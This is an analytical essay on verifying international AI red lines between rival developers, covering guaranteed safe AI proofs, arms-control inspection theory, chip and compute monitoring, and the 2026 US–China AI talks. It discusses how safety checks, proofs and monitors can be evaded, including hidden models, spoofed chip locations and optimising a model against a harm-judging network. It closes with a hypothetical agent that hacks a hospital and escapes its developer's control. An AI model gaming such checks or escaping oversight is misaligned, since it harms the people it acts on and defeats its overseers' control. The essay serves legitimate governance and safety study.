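For biological weapons, the world model may be as hazardous as the test questions. To judge whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, the model would have to represent which organisms, changes and laboratory steps work. Anyone who had the model could then search for the plan it rated most likely to succeed. The programme's machine-learning work included building world models, and Dalrymple had a related reason for keeping that work in a secure setting: success would make AI substantially easier to misuse.

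A and B could reduce the danger by using a cruder world model, for example one that treats every detailed answer about growing viruses as harmful, without representing whether the method would work. Such a model would reveal little, but A's system could satisfy it only by refusing questions that vaccine researchers ask every day. Alternatively, a few biologists from both sides could examine a detailed world model under guard. This might be enough for B, but the public would have to trust the biologists.

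If A wrote the world model, B would also suspect A of slipping in a convenient assumption, perhaps that nobody without a degree can carry out a certain step. Dalrymple envisages people reviewing every change to the models and specifications, as programmers review each other's code. That is feasible for a model of an incubator, but a model of biology might run to millions of lines, many written by AI, and one false line could be enough for a dangerous system to pass.

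### When the world model is wrong

Engineers used formal methods to look for design errors in part of the landing computer for NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. This could not guarantee a safe landing, which also depended on the parachute, the rocket engines and the ground. Critics of guaranteed safe AI stress that although mathematicians can prove things about programs and equations, nobody can prove that the equations describe the world correctly.

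Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take doubts about the world model into account, and they give a simple bound. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. The true figure may be much higher, since many errors do no harm, but 37% is all that A could guarantee. The bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows:

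| Steps | Model wrong at most once in 1,000 steps | Model wrong at most once in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 90% |

The formula requires the chance of an error at each step to stay below ε whatever happened in earlier steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error but errors never occur together, an error can be certain over 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. An opponent can also look for situations that the world model gets wrong, and an error rate measured in ordinary use doesn't predict how often errors will occur there.

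A proof doesn't remove the need for tests, because somebody still has to measure ε. By the earlier reasoning about clean trials, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 steps without an error, under conditions that resemble real use. But B can test a shared world model without any of A's secrets, by comparing its predictions with experiments in B's own laboratories. This is an advantage over having to test A's model, except where the experiments would be dangerous.

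B can treat a certificate much like a clean test result. Suppose that, in the earlier thousand cases, flaws in the world model or the specification would let 10% of the 200 models over the line get a certificate. If all 800 harmless models also got one, 20 of the 820 certificates would be wrong, or 2.4%, the same as for a test with a detection probability of 0.9. But proofs are hard to find even for harmless models. If only a fifth of the 800 got a certificate, 20 of 180 would be wrong, or 11%. B's confidence should therefore depend partly on how often honest developers can find a proof.

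The history of bridges suggests that even an imperfect model of the world can prevent many accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers estimate risks and add a safety margin, and they don't usually face an opponent who is looking for a load they forgot.

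It also helps if a system can recover from a mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is wrong, and switching to a safe backup when they appear. An incubator can do this by turning off its heater, but switching A's model to a backup can't take back instructions that a user has already read.

### "Help with a weapon" as a formula

Dalrymple's thesis gives an example specification for a general safety limit. Under it, the probability that someone is harmed with the AI system in charge, but would not have been harmed if the system had done nothing, must be below one in 10,000. The formula is only two lines long, but somebody still has to define its term "Harmed" mathematically.

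A and B's limit is more difficult because it compares people who use the AI model with people who use a search engine. The world model would have to predict how much a person without training in biology would learn from any possible conversation with the AI model, and how much the same person would learn from a search engine alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a cautious approach to human behavior, in which the world model gives a range of things each person might do and the verifier checks that the specification holds for all of them. This could work tolerably well for a self-driving car, since a pedestrian's speed is limited. But someone who reads an answer about viruses might forget it or follow it perfectly in a good laboratory. If the range includes the reader who follows it perfectly, hardly any accurate answer counts as safe. If it doesn't, the guarantee depends on a guess about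 people's skill, which A's trial was meant to measure.

A and B could choose an easier specification, but it would protect them less:

| Possible specification | What A and B would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model never outputs a DNA sequence on an agreed list | The list | The model gives advice in ordinary words |
| A second network never rates the model's answers as dangerous | A trained judge | The judge misses a dangerous answer |
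| Users never score more than 15 points above the search group | A model of how people learn | The scored tasks leave out a dangerous stage |
| Nobody suffers harm that they would otherwise have avoided | A model of people, laboratories and disease | The model is wrong |

The second option is probably the most tempting. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which a neural network decides whether a concept such as harm applies. They also warn that a proxy for harm may stop tracking real harm once a system is optimised against it. A test score used as a red line has the same weakness. If A trained its model to satisfy the neural network, the proof would correctly show that the network approves, but the model could still cause harm.

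Critics think the fourth option is hopeless for now. To know whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to predict what it does in a human body over months or years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a minimal set of genes. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a specialist in software testing, says the approach requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He adds that nobody knows what much of human genetic material does.

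This objection is strongest against a specification that must distinguish harmful viruses from harmless ones. A rule that rejects any sequence resembling a known pathogen does not require simulating a human body, but it would wrongly reject some harmless sequences and could miss dangerous ones that don't resemble any known pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. This argument has some merit, but a verifier may need far more knowledge of the world than an attacker does. The verifier has to rule out every plan in advance, whereas the attacker needs only one that works and can learn from failed attempts.

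### How large a network a proof can cover

Even with a perfect specification, A would have to prove that its network satisfies it. Published proofs about neural networks cover much smaller networks and much simpler properties. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks with 300 artificial neurons each, from a prototype system for preventing drone collisions. They also showed that the general problem for networks of this type is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

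Later tools have proved properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually that tiny changes to one particular picture don't change its label. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 very small transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. Transformers are the type of network behind language models such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A proof about weapons would have to cover anything a user might ask the model.

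Ammann accepts that it may be impractical to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Defenders of the approach reply that the lack of proofs today is weak evidence about the next decade, because AI systems are getting better at mathematics. Better mathematics would help A find certificates, but it would help less with the world model, which depends on facts about biology that nobody has yet measured.

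Engineers can sometimes avoid proving anything about the large network. Dalrymple describes a design in which a program checks, before each action, that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. In the incubator, a large, secret network could choose the heating as long as a simple program cut the power whenever the temperature might otherwise pass 40 degrees. The proof would then cover only the simple program and the backup.

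This design is the best case for premise 5. A keeps its large network secret, and B checks a small program that A can publish. B would still need evidence that every command passes through the checking program and that A has no second incubator running without such a program.

It works much less well for the limit on weapons. To block a dangerous answer, the checking program would have to recognise one, so A and B would again have to define "help with a weapon". Like any filter, the program could at most keep A within a red line on the model's behaviour, not one on its capabilities.

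### ARIA's change of plan

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple aimed for an international agreement of the kind A and B need. He hoped a successful demonstration would make it rational for rivals to use advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He estimated that they would need to be able to complete the safe route in less than 15 years and get more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

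In the May 2026 revision, Ammann says timely international consensus on this approach is less likely and turns to making society more resilient. ARIA had set aside £18 million for adapting AI models, but AI also progressed faster than it expected, so it moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's funding page gives the programme's total budget as £59 million and lists the original machine-learning work as cancelled.

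ARIA cancelled the work after an early phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months developing proposals. It did not report that the method had failed, and the cancellation doesn't show that proofs about advanced AI are impossible. But ARIA will no longer fund the general-purpose method for turning leading AI models into systems with guarantees, which removes the demonstration that might have supported Premise 5.

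Ammann also lists B's main concerns among the open problems. People who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. Sometimes they must also be able to check the proof without seeing sensitive information. She thinks zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and supply-chain security could help, but that adapting them will take further work. So the programme that did most to promote proof certificates still treats checking them without disclosure as an open problem.

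The programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity. According to ARIA, teams will work in eight-week cycles on security-critical software with machine-checked proofs that rest on stated assumptions about what attackers can do. A separate red team will then attack each system. This is useful even when the proof is correct, because the red team can look for attacks that the assumptions left out.

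### Red lines for locks, chips and data centres

Proofs already work well for some software, such as seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. The original proof, from 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around twenty person-years. Ammann reports that components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The effort of proving software correct has historically grown steeply with its size, but she expects AI tools to change that.

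Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several narrow applications that need no detailed model of people or disease. They include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A and B could base red lines on some of these:

| Red line | What A could prove | What B would still have to assume or check |
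|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies the weights without two people's approval | The storage software releases them only after two valid signatures | The hardware works as described, and no other copy exists |
| Nobody trains a model above an agreed size without a licence | The data centre's software refuses larger jobs | Every data centre uses this software, and nobody disguises a large job as several small ones |
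| AI chips stop working when their licence expires | The chip's design contains no way to continue | The factory followed the design, and nobody tampers with the chip |
| DNA synthesisers make nothing on an agreed list | The machine's software rejects every listed sequence | The list is good enough, and nobody assembles the sequence from shorter pieces |

The first of these would partly address the IDAIS red line on self-copying, if A and B count the model's surroundings as part of the system. A could publish the storage software, the specification and the proof without revealing anything about the model, and B could check all three on its own computers. For a red line like this, premise 5 holds almost in full, because the software B needs to see is not what makes A's model valuable.

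The physical assumptions need the most care. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one part of a memory chip can change the data stored next to it. The TEE.fail attack on secure enclaves exploited a similar weakness. A proof that assumes nobody can touch the chip remains valid when somebody does, but it no longer protects anyone. If A owns the building that houses the chip, B has good reason to doubt that assumption.

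Dalrymple and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, along with proofs that the chips do this. B might then inspect a random sample of A's chips, and A would give up much less than by showing B its weights. But if A replaced 1% of its chips with unrestricted copies, B would have to inspect about 300 to be fairly sure of finding one, just as it would when challenging A's answers.

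The DNA rule would not restrict the advice A's model could give. It would still give B some protection, because a terrorist with good instructions would also have to obtain the DNA. To provide that protection, the rule would have to apply to synthesisers everywhere, including those in countries that never signed an agreement about AI. Synthesiser makers could all use the same published software, and any country could check the software's proof without having to trust A or B.

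## Agreements between rival states

A government can check the proof for a published program from its own territory. But to find out whether every data centre in a rival's territory runs that program, it has to inspect them, and the rival may refuse. If A's and B's governments back the agreement on biological weapons, they face the same problem with A's models. Arms negotiators have struggled with this problem since at least the 1920s.

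### Enough access for B, but not too much for A

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit arms races, even though the races are so expensive that both sides could usually gain by doing so. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that such inspectors would also learn things that could help their own side in a war or an arms race.

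An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Let x be the share of A's sites and records that B's inspectors may see, from 0 to 1. Let d(x) be the chance that they would detect a crossing, and e(x) the value to B of the other secrets they would learn. The conditions are:

d(x) ≥ d_min and e(x) ≤ e_max

When state B monitors whether rival state A is keeping an agreement, the monitoring must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that detection must be likely enough to deter A from cheating. The security requirement is that B must not learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

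Some invented numbers show how deterring cheating can conflict with protecting secrets. Suppose A would gain 70 units by crossing the line in secret and lose 30 if caught. If d is the probability of detection, A has no incentive to cheat when 30d ≥ 70(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.7. If inspectors who see a share x of the sites and records detect a crossing with probability x, they must see at least 70%. Suppose also their access gives B secrets worth 50x, while the agreement is worth 20 to B. A can then allow at most 40%, so no level of access meets both limits.

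A better tool that shows inspectors only what they need might halve the exposure to 25x. A could then allow up to 80%, and any level between 70% and 80% would satisfy both sides.

| Case | Least access B needs | Most access A can allow | Levels that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection | 70% | 40% | None |
| A tool halves the exposure | 70% | 80% | 70% to 80% |
| Getting caught costs A 130 instead of 30 | 35% | 40% | 35% to 40% |
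| B ignores half of the crossings it detects | 140%, which is impossible | 40% | None |

A heavier penalty can also open a range, because it deters A even when detection is less likely. The last row is the sceptics' case. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If A expects B to ignore violations, even perfect inspection won't deter A.

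Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, some level of access is always enough to sustain an agreement, even without perfect detection and however strong the temptation to cheat. In their model, an agreement is therefore impossible only when inspections also reveal other information.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. But it had obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that had concealed the programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. A state could misread a rival's refusal to open a data centre in the same way.

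The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how often the trade-off prevented an agreement. Domestic politics can matter too. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

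### What a rival learns from a model

Inspectors who count missiles learn how many a country has, which may be the number the treaty limits, but they can't build a missile from the count. If state B's inspectors had access to the weights of state A's model, they could copy the whole model. Even if they could only question a version that doesn't refuse requests, they would learn what it does well and where it fails. If A's army used a related model, B would have some idea of how to mislead it. B would also learn from the results how far ahead A is, and details of A's training could help B catch up.

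B could use some of these secrets without breaking the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B exploits what it has learned by attacking or by building up its own arms, both of which end the deal. But a company could copy a rival's training method without breaking a limit on help with biological weapons. A would therefore have to weigh the loss of its lead against the agreement's value to it, even if it was sure that B would never break the agreement.

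Models also have the features that, according to Coe and Vaynman, make the trade-off severe. Inspections must be more intrusive if their target is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian, and they expose more if the target is near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and don't look like civilian ships. A general-purpose model is even harder to limit, because the same version may help both a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for states, which may want to restrain military competition over a technology without giving up its civilian uses.

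The leader and the follower have different interests. Suppose state A is a year ahead of state B. A has more technical secrets to lose, so it would prefer checks that don't look inside its models. B would gain more from access to the other side's models, since even an honest inspector is likely to learn something useful. The kind of limit also matters, because a cap on what models can do would stop A first and let B catch up, whereas a halt to all large training runs would keep B behind.

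B may also have things to hide. It might be further behind than A thinks, or it might own chips that it obtained despite A's export controls. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. But a follower that publishes its weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3, reveals little by showing inspectors the same files.

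Even talks about safety can reveal information to a rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value such talks because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That could also make Beijing reluctant to say much.

### Models that nobody declares

Even if the two sides solve all of this for the model that A has declared, and B's test of it has a detection probability of 0.9, A could still train a second model in secret and submit the first to an honest test. B therefore also needs evidence that A's declaration is complete, meaning that A has declared every model it should have. A formal guarantee has the same gap, because a certificate covers one particular network and establishes nothing about a network that A never mentioned.

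Baker and colleagues note that a cheat will choose the kind of violation least likely to be detected, so B's overall detection probability is that of its weakest check. If B has only a 30% chance of discovering an undeclared model, A would use one to cross the line. A clean result then lowers B's suspicion from 20% to 14.9%, the same drop as with A's own weak test, even though the test of the declared model is now excellent.

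Iraq also illustrates this gap. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States. For years after the war, it also concealed most of its biological weapons programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

A finished model is even easier to hide, since its weights fit on a few storage drives. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for months. Most proposals for completeness therefore look for the chips. Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions:

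- Did the declared models and their outputs come about as A says?
- Do those models have the required properties, such as a low enough score on a test?
- Does A's account cover everything that its known data centres did?
- Does A have hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips?

Sealed tests and proofs mainly help with the first two questions. B needs a good answer to all four.

### Six layers of checks

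Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which combines similar methods for answering all four questions. They believe that a full version of any one layer could be enough on its own. They drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts. Their report had not yet gone through formal peer review.

| Layer | How it could reveal a crossing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the chipmaker, and existing chips may need replacing |
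| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with A's account | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters estimate total computing, and a secure cluster repeats part of the declared work | Both sides need a cluster they trust, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches through a narrow, non-public channel | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
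| Interviews with staff | Different people's accounts fail to match | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties find the evidence hard to check |

The first three layers protect A's secrets much as a sealed test does. A machine analyses the data in confidence and should reveal only whether A's account is correct. Staff-based methods protect secrets through narrow rules about what people may report. Intelligence agencies offer A no protection, though A cannot stop a rival from spying anyway.

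Several imperfect layers can together make detection likely. If three independent layers each have an even chance of detecting a crossing, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems more convincing for the technical layers than for whistleblowing, interviews and spying. If only twenty people know about a secret model and all of them are loyal, whistleblowing and interviews will probably both fail, and spies will have few people to recruit.

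States could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but they could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but many of these systems have yet to be built or stress-tested.

Their scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users, so it misses some dangerous activities. Training a model from scratch may well need that much computing, but removing a finished model's refusals or running it for a few scientists doesn't. They acknowledge that a leading model may be dangerous even in small-scale use. The scheme also leaves others to decide how to punish violations.

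### Counting chips and chip-hours

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart break the problem into more practical steps: finding the chips, showing that they are not carrying out a forbidden training run, and confirming that tests used the right model. They imagine the United States and China trying to check on each other, with both governments deeply involved in AI development.

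Inspectors would find the chips by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and several data centres may soon be able to train a model together as if they were one. They would count the existing chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. States could begin this at once if they let the inspectors in.

Newer chips could report their own location. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A delayed reply could make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. The method shows only a rough location, which also helps A, because an enemy could use the exact addresses of data centres to choose targets. But anyone who extracts the chip's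 secret key could have another device answer in its place.

The chip count has to be very accurate. If factories have made a million advanced chips and inspectors can find 97% of them, 30,000 are missing, which is far more than the thousands that Baker and colleagues treat as large-scale.

The next step is to account for what the chips did. Suppose a forbidden training run would take 5 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If A can account for 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are too few for the forbidden run. But twenty such centres would have 6 million unexplained chip-hours a month, which is enough for the run, and a single centre would accumulate enough in 17 months. B therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across sites and over time.

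B could test A's account by repeating randomly chosen parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Power readings alone probably could not reliably distinguish training from other work if a state tried to disguise the training. Scher and Thiergart think the readings would be more useful if inspectors could temporarily see the code, since they would then have correctly labelled examples.

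They see more promise in limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside world. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to everything else. Chips that train a model together usually have to share a correction for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, which would take over five and a half hours to send at a limit of 10 megabytes a second. The same connection could carry 2,500 answers a second if each took four kilobytes. A could therefore keep serving customers, while training across groups would be too slow to be practical.

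This check requires no access to A's code or weights, but engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, uses much of its computing to produce text, which the limit allows. The limit also would not keep the weights inside the building, because at that speed someone could copy the whole 200-gigabyte model out overnight.

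Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they describe need years of research before use. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. But under Coe and Vaynman's theory, inspectors who make up for a missing tool by seeing more also expose more of the inspected state's secrets.

### Red lines that chips can help to check

Checks on computing are most useful for red lines on development. They can help with some limits on behaviour, but show very little about capability.

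| Red line | What checks on computing could show | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Whether A has enough unexplained chip-hours for one | Whether a better method has made smaller runs just as dangerous |
| No system that updates its own weights in real time | Whether chips that serve users also appear to be training | Whether small updates are too slight to notice |
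| No use of AI to build more capable AI | How much computing goes into training and experiments | Whether people or AI systems design the experiments |
| No model copies itself out of the data centre | Whether large amounts of data leave | Whether the model makes copies inside |
| No model gives more than 15 points of help with biological weapons | Which model A ran, and how large its training was | How much help the model gives |
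| Humans take part in military decisions | Almost nothing | Who decided, and whether that person used any judgement |

Such checks could give B good reason to believe that A has not trained a large undeclared model, so B could concentrate on testing the declared ones. But to judge how much those models help with biological weapons, B would still need the access that A is reluctant to give.

The two governments could limit training runs instead. This limit would be much easier to check, but it would forbid some harmless models and miss any dangerous ones that A could train with less computing. Rivals may accept a poorly targeted limit because they can verify it.

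### What nuclear inspectors saw

Dalrymple and colleagues cite nuclear treaties to show the value of checks that require little trust. The history partly supports them, but states protected many secrets by limiting only what they could check without seeing much else.

The interwar naval treaties needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". The same powers reached no agreement on air and land forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and inspectors would have learned too much. An AI data centre that uses as much electricity as a city may be as hard to hide as a battleship, since outsiders can see it being built. A trained model is more like the aircraft, because it could be switched from civilian to military use and inspecting it could reveal too much.

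Satellites made a similar difference during the Cold War. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 with SALT I, because by then each side could count the other's missile silos from space without either having to admit the other's inspectors.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required inspectors because the missiles it banned moved on trucks and satellites could miss them. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", but later realised that it could not accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The final treaty gave inspectors access to some sites and protected the secrets of others. At a Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted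 missiles also made there. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the inspections would detect enough.

In the example with A and B, the sensor is the kind of tool that makes a range of access possible. It worked because the forbidden missile differed physically from the permitted ones. An AI model, however, shows no outward sign of a dangerous ability that it isn't using.

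Coe and Vaynman make another comparison that is closer to AI. They argue that states could more easily check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs than a ban on turning it into bombs. Producing the material takes a few large plants that work slowly. Turning it into weapons is small-scale work that a state could do quickly at many military bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this pattern. It included close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

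In this comparison, AI chips are like the plants, and giving a model a dangerous ability is like building the bomb. Nuclear history therefore gives more support to limits on chips than to limits on what a model can do. But a bomb uses up its material, whereas A can copy a trained model as often as it likes and reuse the chips to train another.

The comparison with nuclear arms control gives less support to mathematical proofs. Inspectors relied on counts, measurements and satellite photographs, and accepted some chance of missing a violation. Their experience supports Dalrymple and colleagues' view that states may sign an agreement because they can check compliance, but it gives little reason to expect that states will have a proof about a general-purpose model to check.

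Good checks don't guarantee that an agreement will last. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty's transparency process in 2023. By then, the United States and Russia had abandoned the INF Treaty and two other agreements on arms and military overflights in Europe. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

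### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, the United States and China began formal talks on AI. The first session took place within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a standing dialogue.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, but their commitments are otherwise nearly the same: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting by or in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither passage mentions verification, inspections or a limit on what models may do. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report published a few days later, adds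 that it was still unclear which incidents would require using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also lists this among the aims of the talks. If the two countries agreed on computing budgets or on how to count refusals, each would find the other's published results easier to interpret. But one country could know exactly how the other tests its models and still have no evidence that the other reported the results honestly.

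Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). China's account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026).

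It may be too early to expect more. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing in principle to make a deal before it matters how they would verify one. The signs of that willingness are mixed. The Straits Times reports that Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead and that Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, says the modest results in September may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

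Even the incident channel will expose some secrets. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If one of A's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a useful warning would have to explain how the agent got in and what might stop it. That explanation could also show B what A's agents can do and how they escaped A's control.
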